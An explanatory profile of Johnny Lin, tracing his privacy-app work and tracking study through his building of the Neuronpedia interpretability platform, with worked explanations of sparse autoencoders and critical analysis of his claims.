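# Johnny Lin, creator of Neuronpedia: background, writing and stated aims

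## Who is Johnny Lin, and how did he come to work on interpretability?

Johnny Lin is a software engineer and the creator of Neuronpedia, a free public website for examining what goes on inside AI language models. The site serves interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Lin came to the field from consumer apps and privacy software and was, by his own account, fairly new to AI. He began building the site in 2023 and announced the release of its code in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025). According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), he is its primary contributor, Decode Research builds and operates it, and Ashgro, a nonprofit, is its fiscal sponsor.

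### The App Store essay and Lockdown

Lin worked as an engineer at Apple, where, according to Tech.co's *iOS Features Offer 'False Sense of Privacy,' Says Former Apple Engineer*, he worked on iCloud. In June 2017, by then an independent app developer, he published an essay on Medium, *How to make $80,000 per month on the Apple App Store*. While scrolling through the top-grossing Productivity apps, among Dropbox, Evernote and Microsoft, he had found an app called "Mobile protection :Clean & Security VPN" at number ten. A dubious VPN, or virtual private network, is a serious matter because a VPN sends all of a device's internet traffic through its operator's servers.

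Reisinger (2017), in *How a Little-Known iPhone App Earns $80,000 Per Month*, retold the investigation for Fortune. The analytics firm Sensor Tower put the app's revenue at $80,000 a month. Lin installed it and got a request for his contacts, then an offer of a virus scanner at $99.99 for seven days, or about $400 a month. At that price, about 200 subscribers would bring in $80,000 a month. The revenue is an outside estimate, but anyone who installed the app could check the price. Lin traced the app's visibility to App Store search ads, which Apple had unveiled the year before and which developers of such apps used to buy the top place in the search results. He found the ads almost impossible to tell from real results, though Reisinger pointed out that they carried a blue "ad" tag. Lin also objected on moral grounds, and The Brooks Review (2017), in a post of the same title, quoted his anger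 at apps "whose functionality is purely to steal from the less well-informed."

That same year Lin and Rahul Dewan, another former Apple engineer, started a VPN company, Confirmed VPN. In an interview for HostingAdvice's *Block Data Tracking Attempts with Lockdown*, Lin said one reason was Onavo, a VPN that Facebook had bought and then used to study what its users did online. Confirmed VPN published its code and ownership so that outsiders could check them, and its audit report cited the lines that encrypt a customer's data, so that people could read "every single line of code that your data is piped through". Lin had a low opinion of legislation, which he expected to hurt small firms more than Google or Facebook.

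Lockdown came next. It is a firewall that runs on the phone and blocks connections to known trackers from every app, whereas an ordinary ad blocker covers only the browser. MacRumors' *New 'Lockdown' Firewall App Lets You Block Any Connection to Any Domain* (2019) covered its launch. The founders of Lockdown Privacy trace the idea to a data-mining company that offered to pay them monthly to put "this little piece of code" into their apps. The code would have reported each user's location and habits. They declined, but found that many other developers had accepted.

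The company's blog, Lockdown Privacy's *Transparency Matters*, developed the argument further. In December 2020 Apple had begun to show privacy labels in its store that developers filled in themselves. *Apple's "Privacy Nutrition Labels" Are a Blessing and a Curse*, a post credited to Lin, illustrates the incentives with two email apps that both collect basic analytics. The honest developer discloses this and the dishonest one declares that the app collects nothing, so a customer who cares about privacy picks the dishonest developer's app. In 2021 Lockdown introduced OpenAudit, a scheme in which every privacy claim must cite specific code or documentation, and outside auditors confirm that the reference supports the claim. Lockdown's own audit contained 582 references, each verified twice.

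### The tracking study of 2021

Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency in April 2021. The feature shows iPhone users a dialog with two choices, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Refusing stops advertisers from using the identifier that normally lets them follow a person between apps. That September, Lockdown Privacy (2021) published a test of what else changes when a user refuses. The study is unsigned, but *Study by Lockdown Privacy Finds Big-Name Apps Like DoorDash, Peacock TV* credits it to Johnny Lin and Sean Halloran.

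They tested ten highly ranked apps on one iPhone XR. For each app, they signed up as a new user, refused tracking, and used the app for no more than two minutes. They then reset everything and repeated the test with tracking allowed. Lockdown's log recorded attempts to contact third-party trackers. Across the ten apps, they counted 50 active trackers under either setting, with 756 contact attempts when tracking was refused and 853 when it was allowed.

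Only seven of the ten apps allow a comparison. Telegram contacted no trackers, and Starbucks and Cash App never showed the dialog, so the 46 attempts from those two apps are counted in both totals.

| App | Attempts, tracking refused | Attempts, tracking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 39 | 42 |
| Grubhub | 222 | 302 |
| Run Rich 3D | 53 | 53 |
| Streamer Life! | 169 | 144 |
| Subway Surfers | 42 | 41 |
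| DoorDash | 170 | 168 |
| Peacock TV | 15 | 57 |
| All seven | 710 | 807 |

Grubhub alone supplies 80 of the 97 fewer attempts, and Streamer Life! made 25 more after a refusal than after permission. With one run per setting, nobody can separate the effect of the button from the accidents of two minutes' tapping. (The authors' "~13%" reduction is also a little off: 97 is 11% of 853.)

Even a test this small was enough to show that Grubhub sent the user's name and exact location to the marketing firm Braze after the user refused tracking, and that Run Rich 3D sent an ad network the second at which the phone had last restarted. Details like the restart time can help to recognise a phone without Apple's identifier. Lin and Halloran also set up a dummy app with the tracking service Kochava and found that a developer could keep tracking people who had refused by making a few clicks on its dashboard,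 while a second service, AppsFlyer, required only one click.

The test doesn't show how common this was across the App Store. The authors called Apple's feature "functionally useless", but their results don't support so strong a verdict. They didn't report measuring what withholding the identifier achieves, which is the part Apple controls. They also counted any unnecessary sending of data to a third party as tracking, while Apple's narrower definition covered linking data across companies for advertising, with several exceptions. Their company made its money from privacy software. Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) reached a more mixed verdict in *Goodbye Tracking?*, an academic study of the same feature. In a passage quoted in *Plenty of Tracking Despite App Tracking Transparency*, they wrote that Apple's changes made it harder to track individuals but also provoked a "counter-movement"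 and strengthened companies that already held large stores of data.

Lin and Halloran said people could trust their results because Lockdown was open source and anyone with an iPhone could repeat the test. They couldn't tell what AppsFlyer's software collected, because it was closed source and encrypted the data it sent, and they urged Apple to take a hard line against trackers of that kind. Lin later argued for openness in AI research too, though this doesn't prove that one view led to the other.

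### From privacy to AI

Lockdown was acquired before Lin turned to AI. In February 2023, Lockdown Privacy announced on its blog that Appex Group of Boston had acquired it, and credited its two-person team with growing the app organically to over a million users. But the company's own website lists the buyer as Newry Global Media of Madrid and the year as 2022.

The evidence that this Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia is a set of matching details, not a page that names both ventures. Neuronpedia introduces its creator as "an ex-Apple engineer who previously founded a privacy startup", and its terms of use mention writing in Fast Company and the Washington Post. On the Manifund fundraising page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin wrote that his most popular app had passed 1,000,000 organic downloads. All of these details fit Lockdown.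 Fast Company re-posted the essay on privacy labels, and the Washington Post reported the tracking study. It is therefore very unlikely that these are two people with the same name.

After moving on from his startup, Lin asked for career advice from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people find work on what it considers the world's most pressing problems. It put him in touch with William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, who gave him informal guidance, in a personal capacity, about which products might be useful to the field. Lin's first prototype was a reference website for neurons, which he turned into a game within three weeks. He drew on data and tools that OpenAI had published for explaining neurons automatically, and on Neuroscope, a catalogue of the texts that neurons respond to, built by the researcher Neel Nanda. Lin worked full time, without revenue, and paid for the servers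 himself.

When a commenter on Manifund doubted that naming neurons would help AI safety, Lin began his reply by saying he was "by no means an expert in mechanistic interpretability", and suggested that someone with an academic background could better explain why neurons are worth understanding. He then argued that lessons from small models might carry over to large ones, and that if people could find the neurons behind, say, violent actions, they might be able to weaken them, at the risk of damaging something else. Austin Chen, who gave the project an early grant through Manifund, was confident that the website was very well made but had little sense of whether it would help technical safety work.

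### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. A neuron is one of the many simple units that do this work. For each token, it outputs a number called its activation, which is high when the neuron responds strongly. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the passages where its activation is highest and look for what they have in common.

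A single neuron often responds to unrelated things. It might respond, for example, to the letter c in the middle of a word and also to the names of towns near Berlin. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron with one meaning monosemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. This works because any one stretch of text contains only a few concepts.

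If that is right, the better unit of study is the feature, a weighted combination of neurons that ideally represents one concept. Geometrically, a feature is a direction in the space of the model's activity, and Lin's early posts use the word "direction" for it.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that looks for such directions. Researchers run the language model over a great deal of text, save its activations, and train the autoencoder to compress and rebuild them in a particular way. Write x for the activations on one token. The autoencoder encodes x as a new list f, with one number per feature, and then rebuilds x from f. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

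loss = ‖x − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …), where f = ReLU(Ex + b)

E and b are the encoder's learned parameters, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. D holds one direction for each feature, so Df is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activation of all the features multiplied by λ. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making f tiny and D huge.

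Take a toy model with two neurons and three features: months of the year, with direction (0.6, 0.8); recipes, with (0.8, −0.6); and French, with (−1, 0). Let b be zero and let the encoder use the same directions. On a token in a date, suppose the neurons output x = (3, 4). The encoder multiplies and adds:

- months: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- recipes: 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0
- French: −1 × 3 + 0 × 4 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0

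So f = (5, 0, 0), and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives back (3, 4). On a token in a recipe, the neurons might output (4, −3), and the same steps give f = (0, 5, 0). The first neuron looks polysemantic because it is active on both tokens, at 3 and at 4, while the first two features are each active on only one token.

The penalty pushes training toward this solution. With λ = 0.1, the penalty for the date token is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. An autoencoder that copied the two neurons as its features would also rebuild x perfectly, but with f = (3, 4) its penalty would be 0.7. As a side effect, the penalty also pushes readings slightly too low. If the months feature reads 4.95 instead of 5, the error rises by 0.0025 but the penalty falls by 0.005, so the total loss is lower.

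The training formula rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and does not refer to meaning. Researchers hope that features found this way will match concepts a person can recognise. A person or another AI model has to propose a label, such as "months", after reading the texts on which a feature is most active. Lin and the researcher Joseph Bloom put about 294,000 of these features online for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards.

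## What did Lin first want Neuronpedia to be, and why did he change it?

Neuronpedia began as a game. Lin announced it on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, dates the post to 26 July 2023. He wanted to make "the Wikipedia for neurons", with players writing the entries. Their explanations were supposed to help researchers build safer models. Lin also wanted the game to interest the public in AI safety, so he designed it for people with no technical knowledge.

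Lin wanted millions of people to play Neuronpedia every day, as they do Wordle, and AI companies to post new versions of their models as "campaigns" for players to work through. He wrote on Manifund that he could think of nothing more meaningful than redirecting the energy of millions of people into AI safety, "even if they don't realize they're doing it".

### One round of the game

The first campaign covered the neurons in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small. Players saw one neuron at a time (Lin called it a "puzzle") with the passages that activated it most strongly (the "clues"). They could vote for an existing explanation, write a new one, or skip to the next neuron. Skipping also earned a point. One tester complained that this made points meaningless, and Lin replied that if only votes earned points, people would be tempted to vote for bad explanations.

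A new explanation needed a score, and for this Lin used a method that OpenAI had published two months earlier. According to the credits of Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the first version of the method came from William Saunders, Lin's informal adviser. It treats an explanation as a prediction. GPT-4 reads the explanation and 20 passages, and guesses how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between those guesses and the real activations:

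score = Σ(g − ḡ)(a − ā) / √[Σ(g − ḡ)² × Σ(a − ā)²]

Here g is the guess for a token, a is the real activation, and ḡ and ā are their averages over all tokens. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

Each score cost Lin about $0.24, which he paid himself, so he limited players to three new explanations a day and later raised the limit to ten. (The documentation for Neuronpedia's scorer gives a slightly higher figure, $0.30 for 20 passages of 64 tokens.) Votes needed no scoring, but if a million people had each written one explanation a day, scoring would have cost $240,000 a day, so the game could not have grown to the size Lin imagined without a much cheaper way to score.

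### Were neurons the right thing to explain?

Lin's announcement listed ten ways the project could fail. Some were ordinary risks for a new app, such as bugs, spam, lack of money and a game that wasn't engaging enough. He also worried that AI companies might shut the site down with copyright claims, that even the best human explanations might not be good, that the scoring might be bad and impossible to improve, and that the project might be too slow to stop a misaligned AI. The second risk on his list was that neurons might be the wrong "unit" for interpretability and that Neuronpedia would be unable to adapt to the right one.

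Readers liked the site, but several focused on that second point. Neel Nanda, whose catalogue of neurons Lin was using, said the core problem was that neurons are often polysemantic, so a single explanation can't describe them. He thought this was "pretty insurmountable", but didn't think it ruled out the website, and suggested a button for marking a neuron as a "polysemantic mess".

A commenter named Adam, who was building a similar tool, also objected that two neurons may activate on similar words but do quite different jobs, because they read and write different things in the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model updates layer by layer. A player who sees only the words can't tell such neurons apart. The first neuron Adam got in the game came with the machine-written explanation "words related to expressing personal emotions or feelings". He thought this didn't fit at all,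 but he struggled to write a better one.

Hoagy Cunningham, a researcher working on sparse autoencoders, said his group's best guess was that researchers should study features, which he called directions, rather than neurons. The features they had found were easier to interpret, but didn't account for everything in the model's activity. He offered to supply a set for the layer that people were already playing.

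Lin accepted most of this. He suggested several stopgaps to Nanda, including the button, votes for more than one explanation, and explanations joined by "or", such as "cat or tomato or purple". But in reply to another player, he recognized that a neuron with four or five meanings would need an unwieldy joined explanation, and that players could submit the same one again with the parts in a different order. Separate explanations would avoid this, but the site would then probably need ranked-choice voting. He told Cunningham that moving beyond neurons was "a high priority" and opened a channel for it on the project's chat server.

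He kept his word fairly quickly. When he announced version 1.0 on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the game already included features from Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aidan Ewart. Lin found them less polysemantic than neurons, but there were only about 3,000 usable ones because he lacked computing power and the researchers lacked time. The objection about units led Lin to change what the game contained, but not to drop the game.

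### Did players beat GPT-4?

By version 1.0 the word puzzle had become a role-playing game with pixel art, potions, a leaderboard and a shop. Players wrote explanations in "Explain Mode" and checked other people's in "Dig Mode", where they earned "Bones" to spend on hats for their character and its pet. The widely read blog Astral Codex Ten pointed readers to Lin's "attempt to gamify explaining AI" in *Open Thread 305*.

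Lin reported that players wrote more than 3,000 explanations during the beta period, and that over half scored higher than GPT-4's. Players also cast over 500 votes and verified more than 2,000 explanations. The game later collected more than 10,000 explanations from users, and Lin wrote in 2025 that half of these beat GPT-4's.

These figures were an answer to a Manifund commenter who had asked Lin why the network couldn't generate the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 already did, but that its explanations weren't great. OpenAI had similarly reported, in its web post on the same research, that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than humans did.

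Still, the fact that half scored higher doesn't establish that players understood neurons better than GPT-4 did. If they were equally good, players would win about half the time by chance. Players could also see the existing explanations and try again. In the public comments on Neuronpedia, one apologised for "spamming answers" while testing which phrasing would score best, and another resubmitted a slightly worse answer because the first hadn't registered as beating GPT. Players could still help, because a neuron with two attempts at an explanation will often end up with a better one than a neuron with only GPT-4's.

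The first problem Lin listed with the game was a flaw in the score. A neuron's strongest activations might all be on the word "cat", in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat". The best explanation would then be "cat with a color before it", but Lin found that "the word 'cat'" would often score higher.

For example, suppose the 20 passages contain 1,280 tokens, and the neuron outputs 10 on each of 20 coloured cats and 0 on everything else, including two cats with no colour.

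- Given "the word 'cat'", GPT-4 guesses 10 for all 22 cats. It is wrong about two of them, and the score is 0.95.
- Given "cat with a color before it", GPT-4 has to check the preceding word every time. If it overlooks three of the 20 coloured cats, the score is 0.92.

So the vaguer explanation wins, and the choice of passages makes this worse. Lin's scorer used texts on which the neuron was already known to be highly active. Mentions of plain cats would be rare in those texts, and if there were none, "the word 'cat'" could score a perfect 1. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, later described the same bias using the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, but can still get a high correlation. OpenAI's team had also known about the problem, and Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with first noticing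 that the explanations were too broad.

Players noticed this too. One labelled an entry "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points". Another thought the top explanation for a neuron was "accurate by overgeneralizing", and a third wrote that someone else's explanation was better than their own top-scoring one.

Lin considered three remedies: training a model specifically for scoring, letting players score through Dig Mode, or using fixed text-matching rules, which a player called duck_master had suggested. He had built Dig Mode but hadn't yet connected it to the scores, and even once connected, scores from other players would arrive too late for immediate feedback.

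That delay matters in a game, and Lin acknowledged that it was hard to make one both fun and useful. A designer who only wants to keep people playing can generate thousands of easy puzzles. Winning at Wordle feels fair because each puzzle has a definite solution, but a neuron may have no right answer, and a player's good answer may lose to a worse one. Lin was optimistic that clever design could overcome this, and said some players would contribute even if the game was less engaging than Zelda or Mario.

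In his EA Forum post, Lin didn't give the number of players or show whether people outside the field had become interested in AI safety. The published results therefore offer very little evidence about whether he achieved the second of his original aims.

### Looking for red

While the game was still running, Lin was turning the site into a place to search and browse. OpenAI had released a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, and he uploaded its roughly 325,000 active features. He compared them with neurons and published his findings on 31 January 2024 in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (Lin, 2024).

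He began by looking for a feature that represented the colour red. When he typed "red" into the search box, the top feature activated on those three letters anywhere, even inside "Credentials", and only about 35% of its activations concerned the colour. So he gave the model some context, with "My favorite color is red", and sorted the results by their activation on the last word. The first feature also responded to "rediscovered" and "redraw", but the second feature's strongest activations were all on red as a colour, as in "red fruit" and "red door".

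To check whether a feature for the word "red" also responded to the colour, Lin replaced "red" with "crimson" in one of the passages that activated it. The activation was much weaker, but "crimson" still activated the feature more than any other token in the passage, which mentioned many other colours. Among the neurons, the best match he found was a general colour neuron.

Next he reversed the procedure, starting with a text and seeing which concepts the search would pick out. He used a sentence about Homer's *Odyssey* that mentions Odysseus, Ithaca, the Trojan War and "timeless insights into the human condition". For each of the top 25 results, he compared the token that activated it most in this sentence with the tokens that activated it most elsewhere. He counted a match if they were the same or close enough.

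Only 4 of the top 25 neurons matched, but all 25 features did. One of the features had "insight" where the sentence had "insights", so Lin tested it on related words. It responded to "insightful" and "intuition" but not to "absurd".

Then he noticed that 22 of the 25 features came from layer 0, the first layer of the model. When he excluded that layer, 22 of 25 matched. He went on to count the matches in each layer separately, again out of 25:

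| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 17 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Features | 25 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 7 |

Lin concluded that features were better "in every layer", but neurons were one match ahead in layer 8 and tied with features in layer 9. Over all the layers, features matched 204 times out of 300 and neurons 132 times, which is a clear lead but far smaller than 25 to 4.

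The difference probably arose because the search puts the highest activations first. Lin observed that these tended to come from the earliest layers for features and from layers 10 and 11 for neurons. The search across all layers therefore compared features mostly from their best layer with neurons probably from their two worst. Within layer 0 alone, the result was 25 to 17.

Lin couldn't explain why features got worse in later layers, and asked readers who knew more about sparse autoencoders to help. Part of the reason may be that his counting method relies on matching words. A model's early layers stay close to the individual word, while later layers can represent more of the context. Matching words is a poor way to judge a feature like Lin's favourite, in layer 7, which seemed to respond to story synopses in general. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because he also found a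 feature in layer 11 whose activations looked random to him.

He had called the exercise "poking around", and it was limited. He used one passage, decided for himself what was close enough, and knew which results were neurons and which were features. The features also outnumbered GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons by almost nine to one, so he had many more chances to find a good match among them. But his general conclusion held up in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a much larger analysis of two other models, which also found features much easier to interpret than neurons. The paper introduced cheaper ways to score explanations as well.

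Lin also noticed a smaller problem related to the trouble with the game's scorer. The top 20 example activations for a feature in layer 3 were all on the word "love", and GPT-4 had explained the feature as being about love. When Lin replaced "love" with "like", the feature didn't activate, but it did when he tried "hate". Anyone who looked only at the top 20 examples, whether a player or GPT-4, would have missed this. He planned to fix it by grouping near-identical examples together, so that the list would have room for more varied ones.

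### From players to researchers

In an update on Manifund after that post, Lin still reported new game modes, but he also asked interpretability researchers what would make the site more useful to them. The researcher who most influenced his answer was Joseph Bloom, a former data scientist who had trained his own sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. Lin put more than 3,000 of Bloom's features from each of the model's 12 layers on the site and built a dashboard for them before telling Bloom in a comment, adding "I hope you don't mind". Bloom was delighted, and the two then uploaded the full set.

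Within weeks, Lin announced that he was ending the game and that Neuronpedia was "fully pivoting" to become a tool for researchers. Bloom tested the site on his own work, helped decide what to build first, and put Lin in touch with other people in the field. *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, the joint post that followed, said that Lin did the engineering, design and product work full time, while Bloom supported him with high-level direction and product management.

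While the game was still his main product, Lin had already written on the EA Forum that he eventually wanted anyone to be able to upload a language model and have Neuronpedia do all the interpretability work, from finding features to explaining and scoring them. He kept this goal when he stopped relying on players.

In 2025, Lin wrote that the game had been interesting but was "catering to one facet of a specific research question". The players' explanations were meant to help train models that could explain neurons accurately. He and his collaborators wanted to serve more researchers, with more varied interests, and he credited the change to "the direction of Joseph Bloom".

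The number of features would also have been a good reason for the change, although Lin didn't give it in that account. Players had written roughly 10,000 explanations in a little over six months. At that rate, they would have needed about sixteen years to explain all 294,000 of Bloom's features, which came from a single small model.

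## Why does Lin think interpretability needs open, shared infrastructure?

Lin's case for shared infrastructure starts with the number of features, which had grown too large for the game to handle. In March 2024, he and Bloom presented the site to researchers in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. They argued that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) create engineering work that slows research, so someone should do that work once for everybody. When Lin released the code in March 2025, he added reasons for giving it away and an argument about how many lives better AI research might save.

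### Doing the engineering once

A researcher who has trained an SAE still has to collect the texts that activate each feature, store the results and build pages that display them. They also need a running copy of the model to test features on new text. Lin and Bloom wrote that this work could slow or even prevent research, and that it was already a problem with a model as small as GPT-2 Small. By then Neuronpedia had more than 600,000 dashboards, and researchers could have their own SAEs added by filling in a form that took less than five minutes.

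The form was quick, but Lin and Bloom still loaded each SAE by hand, and Bloom told a commenter to expect a wait of one or two weeks. When another reader wanted to download the explanations, Bloom passed on Lin's instructions for fetching any single feature's data, along with Lin's request not to do it "100,000 times in a loop".

Not all of the field's difficulties are engineering problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review Bloom co-wrote, agrees that SAEs are expensive to use on large models. Each layer needs its own SAE, which typically has more parameters than the layer itself. Neuronpedia doesn't reduce that cost, because it hosts SAEs only after they have been trained. The review also describes problems that hosting can't solve. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million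 features, the model did only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The field also lacks a satisfactory definition of a feature.

The engineering has also become easier. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) wrote that building a new interpretability tool with frontier AI models often costs "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They thought the difficulty now lay in finding and organising what people had built. This weakens the 2024 argument about engineering, so the case for a common platform now depends more on what researchers gain from seeing each other's results.

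### Links and common formats

In early 2024, SAEs and their data were scattered across the internet in what the announcement called "wildly different formats". Lin and Bloom wanted researchers to compare the SAEs in one place and find out which were best. They gave almost everything on the site its own link, so that researchers making a claim about a feature could send readers straight to it. Users could also comment on features and collect them in lists, as Bloom did for his own research.

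Lin's work on transcoders is one example. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of one block of a layer from its input. This helps researchers trace how features in one layer activate features in a later layer. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski had trained transcoders for GPT-2 Small and examined 30 features from layer 8 by hand, finding a recognisable pattern in all but one.

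Lin then put about 22,000 dashboards for that layer online and, as he had done with Bloom, told them afterwards, in a comment collected in *All of Johnny Lin's Comments + Replies*. Anyone could now look far beyond the first 30 features or type in a sentence to test a supposed pattern. Dunefsky thanked him for making this available "so fast", and Neel Nanda called it "insanely fast". The layer's page, Neuronpedia's *8-TRES-DC*, was still online in 2026.

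The quick version had no automatic explanations, and Lin had spot-checked only the first few dashboards. A link makes a claim easy to check, but someone still has to check it. And if everyone's features go through the same software, a mistake in that software could affect all of them.

Researchers need common tests as well as common pages to compare whole SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) provides a set of tests. According to its list of contributions, Lin ran evaluations and built the interactive results browser on Neuronpedia. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues call SAEBench "the standard benchmark" for the field in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

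### The comparison with genomics

Lin and Bloom modeled their approach on biology, where researchers around the world use shared databases of genes and proteins. Bloom was somewhat familiar with the field from his earlier work with academic labs and drug companies. The announcement presents the comparison as inspiration and cites no evidence that the databases sped up research in biology.

Genome sequencing provides some good evidence on a related question, whether open access to data leads to more follow-up work. From 1996, the public Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours. A private firm, Celera, sequenced some genes first. For up to two years, it charged for its data and required companies to negotiate licences for commercial discoveries. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) compared 1,682 Celera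 genes with others. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

Celera's genes might have been less promising, so Williams also looked at what happened to the same genes once the restrictions ended, and at whether genes restricted for longer did worse. She concluded that Celera's terms had reduced later research and products by roughly 20 to 30 percent. But she didn't measure whether the prospect of profit had sped up the sequencing, which would count in Celera's favour.

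Her result is more direct evidence for free access than for a shared website. Celera let anyone view its data, but the restrictions still did damage. For Neuronpedia, this makes the licence at least as important as the dashboards. Decode Research's donation page describes the code and data as "MIT-licensed", so anyone may use, change and sell them.

The comparison is weakest on what the databases contain. Williams could count discoveries gene by gene because genes are, in her words, "stable scientific units". When the public project resequenced Celera's genes, it found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the equivalent test on SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in a small model and only 30% in the much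 larger Llama 3 8B. Many of the features that appeared in just one SAE were interpretable. Older types of SAE gave more consistent results, and Ghosh and colleagues found that training on more data also improves consistency, but Paulo and Belrose had already used eight billion tokens for the small model.

A collection of SAE features is therefore unlikely to be a definitive map of a model. This makes a shared copy more useful, because two researchers who each train their own SAE may discuss different features without realising it. A link to a hosted feature ensures that they are at least discussing the same one.

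Models also go out of use, whereas a human gene catalogued in 2001 is still one that people have. The value of an entry on a feature of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, depends on whether findings from one model carry over to others, which Sharkey and colleagues regard as a largely open question.

### Tools that become obsolete

Because the field was changing so fast, Lin and Bloom planned to build tools quickly and expected to discard many of them. They wrote that nobody knew what researchers would find most useful, so some tools would fail and others would be useful only for a while. For example, they might build a visualiser for testing one hypothesis, and nobody would need it once several researchers had tested that hypothesis. They thought Neuronpedia would be doing well if it could "continuously make itself obsolete".

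This is sensible for an early science, but it makes success hard to recognise, because a visualiser that researchers used to settle a question ends up unused, as does one that nobody wanted. Telling them apart would require knowing what researchers learned from each.

Lin and Bloom applied similar reasoning to SAEs themselves. In the announcement, they asked "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that Neuronpedia should help people find out as soon as possible, by comparing SAEs with other techniques and looking for cases where SAEs fail. They called themselves "cautiously optimistic".

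A commenter asked whether SAEs might find patterns in the text a model reads rather than parts of the model's own reasoning. Bloom replied that Anthropic had trained an SAE on a model with random weights, which has learned nothing, and found noticeably different features, many of them tied to single words. But he thought it might be useful for a trained model to capture the patterns in its text too, and he wasn't sure what observation would show that the model didn't use the ones an SAE had found. He said he was "a bit confused" about what the question meant. More dashboards won't settle it, but being able to test and alter features may help.

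Neuronpedia wasn't tied to one method, so it could stay useful even if SAEs disappointed researchers. It already included transcoders, and Lin later added "concepts" from the AxBench project as an alternative to SAE features.

### What the open-source release added

In 2024, anyone could use Neuronpedia, but only Lin's team could change it. He released the code on 31 March 2025. He had opened Lockdown's code so that outsiders could check a company's promises, but he opened Neuronpedia's mainly because it needed more people to work on it. Every collaboration with a researcher produced something new for the site, but Lin wrote that the work was "bottlenecked on our engineering resources" and on the time it took to explain and verify each addition. He hoped researchers would now write the parts they understood best and leave the interface and scaling to his team.

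Researchers could also run a private or public copy of Neuronpedia on their own machines, with their own models and data. They could copy the code and develop it in a different direction, or take only the parts they needed. As a demonstration, Lin gave the coding assistant Claude Code a single prompt, and it built an app called "Steerify" from Neuronpedia's components. His team also adapted the steering tools into a prototype for provoking bad behaviour in a model, and others could extend the prototype to topics such as deception.

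The release included over 4 terabytes of data covering 11 models. It contained more than 60 million features and similar items, about a hundred times the number of dashboards a year earlier, along with over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Anyone running a copy of Neuronpedia could import the data, including the reader who had wanted to download everything and been asked not to overload the server. People who invented a new method could export their results for Lin's team to add to the public collection.

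Lin acknowledged that preparing the code for release required work on security and compatibility, and that his team put most new functions on hold for two months. They had been changing the database from week to week, but would now have to be more careful because a sudden change could break other people's copies. This caution partly conflicts with the earlier plan to build fast and discard. He wrote that the "biggest risk" was that the code wasn't documented or organised well enough for others to use, and he expected his team to keep doing most of the work on collaborations in the near term.

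The licence doesn't oblige anyone to give back, either. A company can run Neuronpedia privately, improve it and publish nothing.

### A 0.01% better chance

In their 2024 announcement, Lin and Bloom wrote that Neuronpedia was "not an AI safety organization". They were testing the more modest idea that the site could speed up valuable research, and said they might become more ambitious later. In a post a year later, Lin connected the work to safety much more directly. He wrote that advanced AI might turn out to be "naturally aligned", meaning well disposed to people and the Earth without anyone making it so, but that there is no benefit in assuming this and it seems unlikely to hold in every situation. He argued that understanding AI models better would improve the chances of aligning them once they are powerful. If Neuronpedia raised the probability of a good outcome "by even 0.01%", he wrote,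 the expected value would be "many, many current and future lives". Decode Research repeats this argument on its donation page as a reason to give.

Lin doesn't work out the sum, but it is short. Suppose that a bad outcome kills everyone, that a good one kills no one, and that 0.01% means one hundredth of a percentage point. For eight billion people:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

The result is an expected value, an average over the possible outcomes. In almost all of them, Neuronpedia makes no difference to who lives. Counting future generations would make the number far larger.

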